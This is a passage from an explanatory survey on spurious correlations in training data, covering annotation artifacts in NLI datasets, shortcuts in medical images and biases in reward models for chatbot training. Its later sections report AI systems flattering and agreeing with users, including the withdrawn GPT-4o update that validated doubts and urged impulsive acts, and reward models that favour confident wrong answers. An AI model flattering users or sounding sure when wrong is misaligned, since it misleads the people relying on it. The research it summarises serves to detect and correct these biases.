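Group DRO and last-layer retraining help only after someone has identified the spurious cue. Developers can audit the data for such cues before deploying any model. Researchers have most closely audited sentences that crowdworkers (people paid to do small tasks online) wrote for language datasets, and images that hospitals took while treating patients.

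### Hiding one of the two sentences

SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, has about 550,000 pairs of sentences for training. The first sentence in each pair, the premise, might be "Two dogs are running through a field." A model must classify the second sentence, the hypothesis, as definitely true given the premise (entailment), definitely false (contradiction) or possibly true (neutral). "There are animals outdoors" follows from the sentence about the dogs, but nobody could know that from the hypothesis alone.

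A partial-input test checks whether a model can find the answer anyway. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, list the steps:

1. Choose which part of the input to keep, such as the hypothesis.
2. Delete the rest from every training and test example.
3. Train a new model from scratch on what remains.
4. Measure its accuracy on the reduced test examples.

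In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) ran the test with ELECTRA-Small, a small language model. The model scored 89.4% when given both sentences and 61.6% when given only the hypothesis. Always choosing the most common label would score 33.3%.

Even a very simple model can often predict the label from the hypothesis alone. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used fastText, a classifier that uses only the words and pairs of neighbouring words in a text. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI correctly this way, and 52% to 54% of MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied text. Feng and colleagues reached 70.1% on SNLI with BERT, a larger language model. Since the score depends on the model, it is only a lower limit on how well the labels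 can be predicted from the hypotheses.

Inference datasets other than SNLI also contain spurious correlations. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) cites a finding by Poliak and colleagues that hypothesis-only models did better than always guessing the most common label in six of ten inference datasets.

### How the writers gave the answers away

The crowdworkers who wrote SNLI saw a premise, usually a photo caption, and had to write one hypothesis for each label. Gururangan and colleagues think the workers used simple strategies to do this quickly. For an entailment, they made a detail more general, for example by changing "dog" to "animal" or "guitar" to "instrument". For a neutral hypothesis, they added a plausible detail that the premise did not confirm or rule out, such as a purpose or a description like "tall". For a contradiction, they used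 "nobody" or "no", or said that the person was asleep. Cats also appear often in contradictions, probably because many of the photographs show dogs.

The instructions may have encouraged this. In their worked example about the dogs in the field, the entailed hypothesis contained "animals" and "outdoors", two of the words that later predicted entailment best. The neutral hypothesis described some puppies running "to catch a stick".

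To find such words, an auditor can compare how often a label occurs with a word to how often it occurs overall, P(label | word) / P(label). Rare words can get high ratios by chance, so Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to every count. Román Jaimes instead scores each pair of neighbouring words by

log(count of the pair with the label) × log(P(label | pair) / P(label)).

An older version of this score multiplies by the count instead of its logarithm. It ranks "in the" first for contradiction, although only 42% of the hypotheses containing that phrase are contradictions. The version with the logarithm ranks "nobody is" first, which occurs in 1,784 training hypotheses, all of them contradictions.

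The length of a hypothesis also helps predict its label. Half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 tokens (words or punctuation marks) are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments. Some workers seem to have written entailments by deleting words from the premise. In 8.8% of entailments, every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, compared with 0.2% of the other hypotheses.

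Collecting the sentences differently can avoid these particular cues. *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2018) describes inference examples made from existing questions and answers. In that paper's data, negation no longer marked the examples without entailment, and length had little or no correlation with the label. Other cues may have replaced them, though. Gobeajă, Hodoroagă and colleagues (2026) found in *idSCD* that the links between words and labels differ enough across datasets that they can help identify which datasets a model trained on.

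The recipes also make some combinations of label and wording very rare. According to *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), only 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples in a common version of MultiNLI are entailments whose hypothesis contains a negation word. Models trained in the ordinary way tend to do worst on neutral examples with negation.

### Testing on people who did not write the training data

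Some habits belong to individual writers. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) studied MultiNLI and two multiple-choice datasets, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. A few workers had written much of each dataset, and one person wrote 24% of the examples in OpenBookQA.

Geva and colleagues first added the writer's identity to each example. Knowing who wrote a science question should not help a model answer it, but accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MultiNLI. The rise on CommonsenseQA, from 53.6% to 55.3%, could be due to chance. Models could also often recognise the most prolific writers from the text alone, particularly in CommonsenseQA.

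They then trained models on examples from some writers and tested them on examples from others. For OpenBookQA, they held out five groups of five less prolific writers and compared accuracy on each group with accuracy on a random split of the same size. Accuracy was lower for all five groups, by 12 to 23 percentage points. Results were mixed on the other two datasets, with losses of up to about 10 points on CommonsenseQA and 5 on MultiNLI.

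A model may score poorly on a new writer's questions only because that person writes hard ones. To check, Geva and colleagues moved 10% to 30% of a held-out writer's examples into the training data. If difficulty were the only problem, a few examples should not help much. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose quickly, by 10 to 20 points, for each of the most prolific writers. The model may have learned a writer's favourite subjects as well as their phrasing, but neither should count as skill at the task. On MultiNLI, the extra examples made little difference.

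Models trained on MultiNLI did fairly well on text from writers who were not in the training data, even though fastText could predict more than half of the dataset's labels from the hypothesis alone. The writers probably share habits. If nearly all of them use "never" in contradictions, a model can rely on that word for new writers too. Geva and colleagues recommend putting different writers in the training and test sets of all such datasets, but this detects only habits that differ between writers.

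### What a partial-input score does not prove

A high partial-input score shows that a model could succeed without the premise, but a model given the premise may still use it.

Gururangan and colleagues divided the test examples into easy ones, which fastText classified correctly from the hypothesis alone, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis. The gap fits that conclusion, but the 72.7% is evidence that the best model did not rely only on the cues fastText used. Because fastText got every hard example wrong, a model that used only the same cues would have scored close to zero on them.

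Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested more directly whether models given the full input rely on the hypothesis alone. They took examples that a partial-input model had answered correctly and edited the premise or other context so that a different answer became right. A full-input model that relied on the hypothesis alone would have kept its old answer, but theirs generally followed the new context, even when the unchanged part contained a strong cue for the old answer. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the test to more tasks and datasets and found that some full-input models still rely on partial-input cues, depending on the task and the data.

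A low score on a partial-input test proves even less. Feng and colleagues built a version of SNLI that would appear clean on any such test, even though two code words together determined the label. They put one code word in the premise (A, C or E) and the other in the hypothesis (B, D or F).

| Premise code | Hypothesis code B | Hypothesis code D | Hypothesis code F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
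| C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each code word occurs once with every label, so a model can't predict the label better than chance from either sentence's code alone. But a model that sees both codes can predict every label correctly without understanding any English.

They looked for a similar pattern in the real SNLI by giving the hypothesis-only model one extra word, the last noun of the premise. Accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, so the extra word let the model solve 15% of the examples it had previously missed. In one of them, the noun was "camera" and the hypothesis said that a boy was crying. People in the captions smile at cameras, so the model correctly predicted a contradiction. Not all of the 15% are necessarily spurious, however. In another example, the noun was "train" and the hypothesis said that a boy was playing with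 toys, where the noun is at least weak evidence.

Deleting the easy examples can create new spurious correlations. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction containing "no" would make the word a predictor of neutral or entailment labels. A model might also have learned something true from the deleted examples, such as that a dog is an animal. The researchers suggest balancing the cues across the labels instead.

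### Changing one sentence and the answer with it

One way to balance a cue is to write counterfactual examples for it. In the method that Kaushik and colleagues introduced in 2020, crowdworkers change an existing example as little as possible to make a different label correct. Gardner and colleagues used the same idea for testing in their 2020 work on contrast sets. They edited test examples by hand so that the right answer changed, then measured consistency, which is how often a model got both the original and the edited version right.

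Consistency is much stricter than accuracy. A model that always answers "contradiction" when "nobody" appears will get the original right and the edited version wrong, so it scores 50% accuracy on the two examples but zero consistency.

Counterfactual examples have a less certain record as training data. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) reports that they did not improve generalization in natural language inference. One possible reason is that a small edit teaches a model about the words the editor changed but little about other cues.

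Hand-written edits are also expensive, so Román Jaimes had a language model write them. The method, from December 2025, works in four steps:

1. Find the word pairs that best predict each label, using the score described earlier, and sample examples that contain them.
2. Have a language model, GPT-5 mini, edit the premise as little as possible so that a different label becomes correct. The hypothesis stays the same.
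3. Have two language models judge the result, and discard it unless both approve.
4. Train an existing SNLI model further on the originals and their edited versions, mixed with an equal number of ordinary SNLI examples drawn afresh for each pass through the data.

The hypothesis "The boys are outside" originally followed from a premise about two boys on a trampoline. After the premise was edited to put the trampoline inside, the same hypothesis contradicted it. Because the hypothesis stays the same while the label changes, the hypothesis alone no longer helps predict the label. In the resulting test set, hypotheses containing "nobody is" are labelled as contradictions exactly half the time.

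| Training | Accuracy on original SNLI | Accuracy on contrast set | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% | 81.6% | 63.5% |
| Further training on originals and edits only | 84.1% | 90.4% | 81.0% |
| Further training with ordinary examples mixed in | 88.4% | 90.3% | 81.0% |

In the first row, the model got both versions right in 63.5% of pairs and averaged 81.6% overall, so it must have got exactly one version right in about 36% of pairs and neither in well under 1%. This is what one would expect if a cue was giving it the right answer to one version of each pair. The hypothesis-only model scored 49.3% on this set with zero consistency. Román Jaimes compares this score with the 41.7% that one would get by always choosing the most common label, but 50% is the more useful comparison because it is the most a model can score if it gives the same answer to both versions. The hypothesis-only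 model was therefore getting exactly one version right in nearly every pair.

The improvement to 81.0% holds on this test, but the test favours the method. The same language model wrote the edits for training and testing and was one of the two judges. Some of the gain could come from the trained model learning the language model's style. The edits also never have "neutral" as their new label, so a model that learned to recognise an edited premise could rule out one of the three answers. A set of contrast examples written by other people would show how much these two problems affect the result.

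### Markers, drains and rulers

Medical images can contain cues that don't come from the patient's body. The hospital markers on chest X-rays mentioned at the start, which Zech and colleagues studied in 2018, cover only a few pixels. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) mention two further cases in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*. DeGrave and colleagues reported in 2021 that systems for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays used shortcuts, including digital watermarks. Other researchers examined chest drains in images used to detect a collapsed lung. Doctors insert a drain to treat the condition after diagnosing it, so a model that relies on drains would tend to miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

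Rulers in photographs of skin lesions work in a similar way. Dermatologists are more likely to measure lesions they suspect are cancerous, so a ruler in the photograph predicts cancer.

An invented example shows how much a marker can contribute to a good score. Two hospitals have 1,000 X-rays each, and 30% of patients have pneumonia at the first but only 1% at the second. A model uses only the marker and gives every patient the average risk for their hospital. Its AUC, the ranking score used earlier for the models of pneumonia deaths, is 0.78 for the two hospitals together. Within either hospital, the model gives everyone the same risk, so its AUC is 0.5, no better than a coin toss.

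Stratified evaluation, which means computing the score separately for each subgroup, can reveal failures. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a review, describes chest X-ray studies in which the share of sick patients that a model correctly identified differed by more than 28 percentage points between racial groups.

For microscope images, the relevant subgroups may be defined by technical details. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer* describes work in which Bustos and colleagues treated the research project, the tissue spot and the glass slide as possible sources of bias.

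### G-AUDIT

Someone has to choose the subgroups before stratifying. Drenkow and colleagues designed G-AUDIT to suggest which subgroups to examine, using the information recorded with each example. These attributes can describe the patient, such as age, or how the data was collected, such as the clinic or image size. An attribute is a risk if it predicts the label (its utility) and a model could infer it from the input (its detectability).

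1. To measure utility, calculate the mutual information between attribute A and label Y, which is how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about Y: MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A), where H is entropy. A correction allows for the number of categories.
2. Divide the dataset into K parts. Train a model on all but one of them to predict the attribute from the input X, which might be an image or a text, and have it predict the attribute for the part left out. Repeat until every example has a prediction, Â.
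3. To measure detectability, calculate the mutual information between the true attribute and the prediction, MI(A; Â).
4. Plot the two scores against each other, and ask someone who knows the field about the attributes that score high on both.

Step 4 needs a person because a genuine cause of the outcome can also score high on both measures.

Step 2 can overstate how detectable an attribute is. If older patients have cancer more often, a model could estimate a patient's age by recognising the cancer, even if the image showed no other sign of age. When the disease shapes the image, G-AUDIT therefore trains a separate attribute model for each label. When the input determines the label instead, G-AUDIT does not separate the examples by label, because doing so could create an artificial link between attribute and input, as in the diagram X → Z ← Y.

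An earlier version of the method, *Data AUDIT* (2023), reliably found nearly imperceptible artefacts that its developers had planted in medical images. Drenkow and colleagues then used G-AUDIT to audit datasets whose problems were not known in advance. One was ISIC 2019, which has 25,331 training images of skin lesions. The task was to tell malignant lesions from benign ones.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
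|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The attributes with the highest scores have nothing to do with the patient. Drenkow and colleagues had resized and cropped every image to the same dimensions, yet a network could still detect the original height and width. The researchers suggest that these are proxies for the camera or the clinic. Skin colour was fairly detectable but had no utility, so in this dataset a model would gain nothing by using it to predict malignancy. The model could still work better on some skin colours than on others.

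For two equally common labels, an attribute with two values has a utility of about 0.05 if it matches the label 63% of the time. To test how much such a weak link could affect a model, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial mark to the images. They began with a mark that always matched the label, then flipped some of its values at random to reduce its utility. They trained a model on these images and tested it twice, once with the mark matching the label as often as in training and once with the mark always indicating the wrong label. When the mark had the same utility as the real image attributes, the AUC was about 0.2 lower in the second test. This is a worst case, since it assumes a cue that is perfectly visible and then completely reverses.

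The second dataset contained 5,201 excerpts from medical records, used to judge whether doctors had described patients in stigmatising language, such as writing that a patient "claims" to brush their teeth. In two of three tasks, the medical specialty had a higher utility than the patient's race or sex. A model might therefore learn to recognise the specialty, but it would still not be neutral towards patients, because all the gynaecology patients were women and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black.

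The third dataset had 34,386 intensive care records, labelled by whether the patient survived. Many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as the absence of a temperature reading. The use of a ventilator or of drugs that support blood pressure was also highly detectable. A missing test can be informative because somebody decided not to order it, and a model that uses this information may fail in a hospital with different rules for ordering tests. For some attributes, the worst-case loss was again as large as 0.2.

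### Cancer slides and tumour grade

*Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (Dawood, Branson and colleagues, 2026) applied stratified evaluation to models trained to predict biomarkers from microscope slides of tumours. Detecting these biomarkers, such as a mutation in a particular gene, would normally require a laboratory test. The study covered 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer.

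Some biomarkers tend to occur together. For example, colorectal tumours with microsatellite instability (MSI), a sign of faulty DNA repair, often also have a mutation in the gene BRAF. A model could appear to detect the mutation when it has only learned what MSI looks like. Doctors use different drugs for the two, so confusing them could lead to the wrong treatment.

Dawood and colleagues first measured which biomarkers occurred together in each group of patients. They then trained several kinds of model and recalculated the AUC within subgroups of patients who shared some other characteristic, such as MSI. The AUC varied substantially between subgroups.

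They also compared the models with tumour grade, a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the tissue looks. For several biomarkers, the models added only modestly to the information from grade. The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* reports scores of just over 80% for the models and about 75% for grade alone. These scores are AUC values, not percentages of patients classified correctly.

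Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File* contains some of the most informative results, because the reviewers asked whether the problem was specific to the models in the first draft. Dawood and colleagues responded by adding models built on TITAN, a large network pretrained on 330,000 slides. The models in the table predict TP53 gene mutations in endometrial cancer. They were trained on patients from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), and CPTAC is a separate collection.

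| Model | TCGA, all patients | TCGA, high grade only | CPTAC, all patients | CPTAC, high grade only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One biomarker at a time | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Several biomarkers together | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

Neither pretraining on so many slides nor learning several biomarkers at once removed the problem. One of the original models did even worse, with an AUC among high-grade tumours of 0.70 in TCGA but 0.36 in CPTAC. An AUC below 0.5 means the model tended to rank patients in the wrong order. Dawood and colleagues attribute this to TP53 mutations being more frequent in high-grade tumours in TCGA but less frequent in them in CPTAC.

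Another reviewer suspected that differences between patient populations, rather than tumour biology, explained the results. When Dawood and colleagues repeated the breast cancer analysis on 717 White patients only, the AUC for oestrogen receptor status still fell from 0.85 overall to 0.66 among grade 1 tumours. Race is therefore unlikely to explain the fall, though other differences between patients could.

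A lower score within one grade does not by itself prove a spurious correlation. If a mutation makes the tissue look more abnormal, that look is a real effect of the mutation, and comparing only tumours of the same grade removes some of the real signal. The results from the second collection are stronger evidence, because there the link had changed and the predictions got worse with it. Either way, a hospital would want to know that the model had added little to the grade already in the patient's file. Dawood and colleagues conclude that such models cannot yet replace molecular tests but could, with caution, help decide which patients to test first.

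### What audits miss

G-AUDIT can examine only recorded attributes. The skin-lesion audit covered seven, and the presence of a ruler was not among them. If rulers predicted malignancy in those images, the audit could have detected this only indirectly, for example if clinics that used rulers also produced larger images. Stratified evaluation has the same limit. In the asthma case, nobody could split patients by treatment because the data did not record it.

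Even basic patient attributes are often unavailable. Walston and colleagues at Osaka Metropolitan University reviewed the published evidence on commercial AI products for radiology and found that the reporting of patient demographics and subgroup performance was inadequate for estimating bias.

Missing entries cause a related problem. Drenkow and colleagues excluded skin images with any missing attribute. But missing values were among the most detectable attributes in the intensive care data, so an audit that drops incomplete records may discard examples that contain a cue.

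G-AUDIT also scores attributes one at a time, so it can miss a pattern that appears only when attributes are combined, as Feng and colleagues showed with their code words. An auditor could test pairs, but 40 attributes form 780 pairs, and some would look suspicious by chance.

Using more detection methods does not necessarily help. *SHORTKIT-ML* compares 13 of them on networks' internal representations of medical images. On one large collection of chest X-rays, only five or six of the 13 flagged the patient's sex, and five flagged race and age. Two of the methods that flagged all three attributes had also reported a shortcut every time on data that contained none.

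Partial-input tests have an advantage here because they don't require a list of attributes. An auditor of skin images could cover the lesion in every photograph and train a classifier on the rest. If the classifier still predicted malignancy well, the surroundings would contain some cue, such as a ruler, even if nobody had thought to check for it. Identifying the cue would take further work, perhaps with heat maps that mark the parts of an image a model used. The test would still miss any cue inside the covered area, such as ink that a surgeon had drawn on the lesion.

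## Studies of human ratings and examples used to train language models

The crowdworkers who wrote SNLI left cues in their wording. People who rate chatbot answers may write nothing, but a reward model trained on their choices can learn any property that the answers they prefer tend to share.

### How a habit of choosing longer answers becomes a reward

If a rater preferred answer A, with score r_A, to answer B, with score r_B, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a penalty of

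−log P(A preferred to B) = log(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

and training minimises the average penalty over all pairs. Each pair pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down, whatever the rater's reason was.

In a hypothetical example, raters compare two equally good answers and pick the one that is 100 words longer 60% of the time. The gap in scores that best fits these choices is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. The same raters pick a correct answer over an incorrect one of equal length 80% of the time, which gives a gap of ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39 points. If the score keeps rising with length at the same rate, an incorrect answer needs about 340 extra words to score as well as a correct one.

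Developers then train a language model to produce answers that score highly, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They usually also penalise the model for moving far from its starting point. The ideal solution multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by e^(βr) and rescales, where r is the score and β sets how strongly it affects the result. With β = 5, a model that wrote the longer and shorter answers equally often before training will write the longer one 88% of the time, although raters chose it only 60% of the time. Some developers skip this training, generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. If four answers are equally good and each is as likely to be long as short, this method returns a long one 94% of the time.

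The same mathematics applies to sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that training makes a model agree with a false claim more often exactly when the average of e^(βr) is higher among the starting model's agreeing answers than among its correcting ones. A few agreeing answers with very high scores can be enough, even if agreeing answers score lower on average. The size of the shift also depends on how often the starting model agrees. With the gap in the length example, training would raise a behaviour from 50% to 88%, but from 1% to only about 7%. In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that such reward gaps were common and changed the models' behaviour in every configuration they tried.

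### Length, agreement and formatting

Answer length was one of the spurious correlations researchers noticed early. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) examined RLHF on three datasets and found that it relied to a surprising extent on making answers longer.

In the same year, Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in several commercial assistants and looked for its source in existing preference data. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarizes their finding that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. It also explains why ordinary quality control can miss such a bias. Developers often check whether raters agree, but raters who work under the same conditions may all share the bias.

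Later studies directly compared the preferences of reward models with those of people. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions, made two versions of an answer to each, one with more of the feature, and asked three people which they preferred. They then gave the same pairs to four reward models and three commercial language models acting as judges.

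The reward models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. Their choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases across all five features, and in more than half of cases for jargon and vagueness. On average, the presence of a feature had a slightly negative correlation with human choices (−0.12) and a positive correlation with the reward models' choices (+0.36).

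The reward models' training data offer a partial explanation. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, raters chose an answer with list formatting over one without it 65.5% of the time, and an answer with jargon over one without it 54.4% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that the models amplified such small imbalances. In ordinary comparisons, an answer with jargon may also be more accurate or more detailed, so raters can choose it without liking the jargon.

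In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the top model on a standard ranking. To check for length bias, they gave each model school mathematics problems, each with an incorrect answer and a correct answer in a short and a long version. The short versions averaged 171 words and the long ones 477. A model without the bias would pick the correct answer equally often in both versions. An older model favoured the long version. The developers of several newer models had curated the training data to remove a preference for length. These models penalised the long version, and so sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a long correct one.

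All five models also gave lower scores to answers that expressed doubt. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. They scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated confidently than when it was hedged, so training a language model on their scores would teach it to sound sure when it is wrong.

To measure agreement with the user, the researchers kept only questions that each reward model answered correctly on its own, then added a user's suggestion. The models favoured wrong suggestions between 24% and 63% of the time. The model that favoured correct suggestions most often, at 99.6%, also favoured wrong ones 58% of the time.

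Reward models can also inherit biases from the base models they are built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models trained on different base models, controlling for the source and amount of preference data. The reward models still differed in ways that matched their base models, so cleaning the ratings would not have removed those differences.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

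In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company thinks went wrong.

The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

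Before the release, the model did well on tests with fixed sets of questions and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because the trial users liked the model. The trial was a poor check for sycophancy because a model that had learned to win approval by agreeing would have done well on the thumbs-up ratings and user preferences it counted. Similarly, a classifier that had learned to recognise cows by the grass around them would do well on held-out photographs of cows on grass.

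The case supports the idea that training on user feedback can make a model more sycophantic, but other changes may also have contributed. The same update changed how the model used memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It did not report a comparison between the released model and one trained without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which would show how much of the sycophancy came from user feedback.

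### Finding cues in preference data

If a developer already suspects a cue, the simplest check is a regression that predicts which of two answers raters preferred from measured differences between them. Some features are easy to count. For example, *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures length in characters and paragraphing by the number of blank lines. The regression can estimate the effect of lists with length held constant, but it cannot correct for anything nobody measured, such as whether the answers with lists were also more accurate.

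Pairs of answers that differ in only one feature give stronger evidence, but they are hard to make. A language model asked to lengthen an answer may also fix an error or change the tone. Bharadwaj and colleagues used a method called RATE, which rewrites each answer twice, first to add the feature and then to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both.

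Both methods require a list of suspects. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, designed a procedure that produces the list from the data:

1. Convert both answers in each pair into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and subtract one from the other.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This small network learns to rebuild each difference from a few entries in a dictionary of features. Here the dictionary has 32 features, and a typical pair uses four.
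3. Show a language model five pairs in which a feature is strong, and ask it to describe how the answers differ. Test the description on 300 other pairs, and drop the feature if the description does not fit.
4. Estimate how each remaining feature affects the choice at equal length, using

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + βz + γℓ),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), z is the strength of the feature in the pair, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α, β and γ are fitted numbers.

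Movva and colleagues applied this method to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. The table lists some of the features they found. LMArena is a website where people vote between two chatbots' answers. PRISM and Community Alignment contain conversations about values, and HH-RLHF is a collection for training helpful and harmless assistants.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate at equal length |
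|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 points |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |
| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 points |

The sustainability result looks like it could lead to a spurious correlation. When the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation for the result, because three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model could learn to give a lower score to any answer that mentions sustainability, even where it is relevant, as in answers to questions about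 the environment.

The features account for much of what a reward model can learn from these data. They predicted choices with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the full text. Some Community Alignment annotators also explained their choices in writing, and the features were often related to the reasons they gave. In 60.4% of 5,000 cases, the explanation matched at least one feature active in that pair. The rate was 33.3% for features picked at random from the inactive ones, so some explanations would match by chance.

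Movva and colleagues acknowledge that a feature can predict people's choices without causing them. Such a feature is still relevant to developers, because a reward model can learn a correlate as easily as a cause. The method cannot find a preference for something that never differs between the two answers, and its embeddings are unlikely to represent whether an answer is correct.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) adds a causal test to automatic discovery. It starts from 50 pairs of answers and generates possible explanations for why a reward model scored one higher. It keeps an explanation only if the model disagreed with human raters on that pair and if adding the suspected feature to the answers and removing it both change the scores as predicted. These explanations describe the reward model rather than the human ratings that Movva and colleagues analyzed with their regression. The two can differ,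 as the figures for jargon suggest.

### Changing the labels or adding new pairs

Once developers know which examples carry an unwanted preference, they can change the labels. On LMArena, voters often chose a harmful answer over a refusal. Movva and colleagues took the 1,000 comparisons in which this pattern was strongest, swapped the winner and the loser, and trained a reward model on the relabeled data. Its accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%. Accuracy on the other questions did not change measurably. The voters may have truly preferred the harmful answers, so this correction replaces their judgment with the developer's.

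Bharadwaj and colleagues added counterfactual pairs to the training data. They looked for comparisons in which neither answer had the unwanted feature, had GPT-4o rewrite the losing answer to include it, and kept the original winner. In every added pair, therefore, the answer with the feature lost. Average disagreement between the reward models and people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on the original RewardBench hardly changed. Disagreement dropped by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Before the correction, the models had chosen answers with lists about as often as people did and sycophantic answers less often, so training them to reject both moved them further from human preferences.

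#### Crome

Causal reward models try to teach the difference between quality and its correlates more generally. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, assume that an answer's true quality depends only on a few causal attributes, such as factual accuracy and relevance. Everything else, including length and formatting, counts as spurious, and nobody has to list it. Their method, Crome, works as follows:

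1. Ask a language model which attributes determine the quality of an answer to the question.
2. Have it rewrite an answer to make one attribute better or worse while changing as little else as possible. Label the better version as the winner.
3. Attach pairs of answers to an unrelated question and label them as ties. Two answers about vaccines, for example, are equally useless to someone who asked for a bread recipe, however long or well formatted they are.
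4. Keep the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and train on them together with the original data.

For pairs with a winner, Crome uses the usual Bradley-Terry penalty. For a tie with a score difference Δ, the penalty is

−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)],

which is smallest when Δ = 0. The ties are there to deal with side effects of step 2. If making an answer clearer also makes it longer, the new winners will tend to be longer, and the reward model could learn length from them. The same pair under an unrelated question teaches it that the extra length has no value by itself.

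Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons. The table gives accuracy on the original RewardBench for Bradley-Terry reward models built on the openly available language model Gemma-2-9B.

| Training | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.1% | 97.3% | 58.9% | 69.3% | 91.2% |
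| RRM | 83.5% | 97.2% | 69.2% | 73.1% | 94.4% |
| Crome | 85.5% | 96.3% | 65.8% | 84.1% | 95.7% |

Crome's largest gain was in safety, and it did worse than RRM on both sets of chat questions. The researchers also tested it in a related design that compares two answers directly, where they paraphrased the answers or added irrelevant text or code. Crome held up better than the other methods on 21 of 23 such changes. This is the best evidence that Crome learned to ignore cues, since its training contained none of those changes.

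The method depends on a language model to choose the attributes and make clean edits, and that model may share the biases of other language models. The supporting theory assumes perfect edits that change a single attribute. From the ties, a reward model might learn only to score all irrelevant answers alike, and still reward length in relevant ones.

### Penalising length

Taking points off for length is cheaper than making new pairs. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested this on Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model. They trained it with the score

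r − λ × (number of tokens)/100,

setting λ to 0, 4 or 8, with four training runs for each value.

| Measure | No penalty | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
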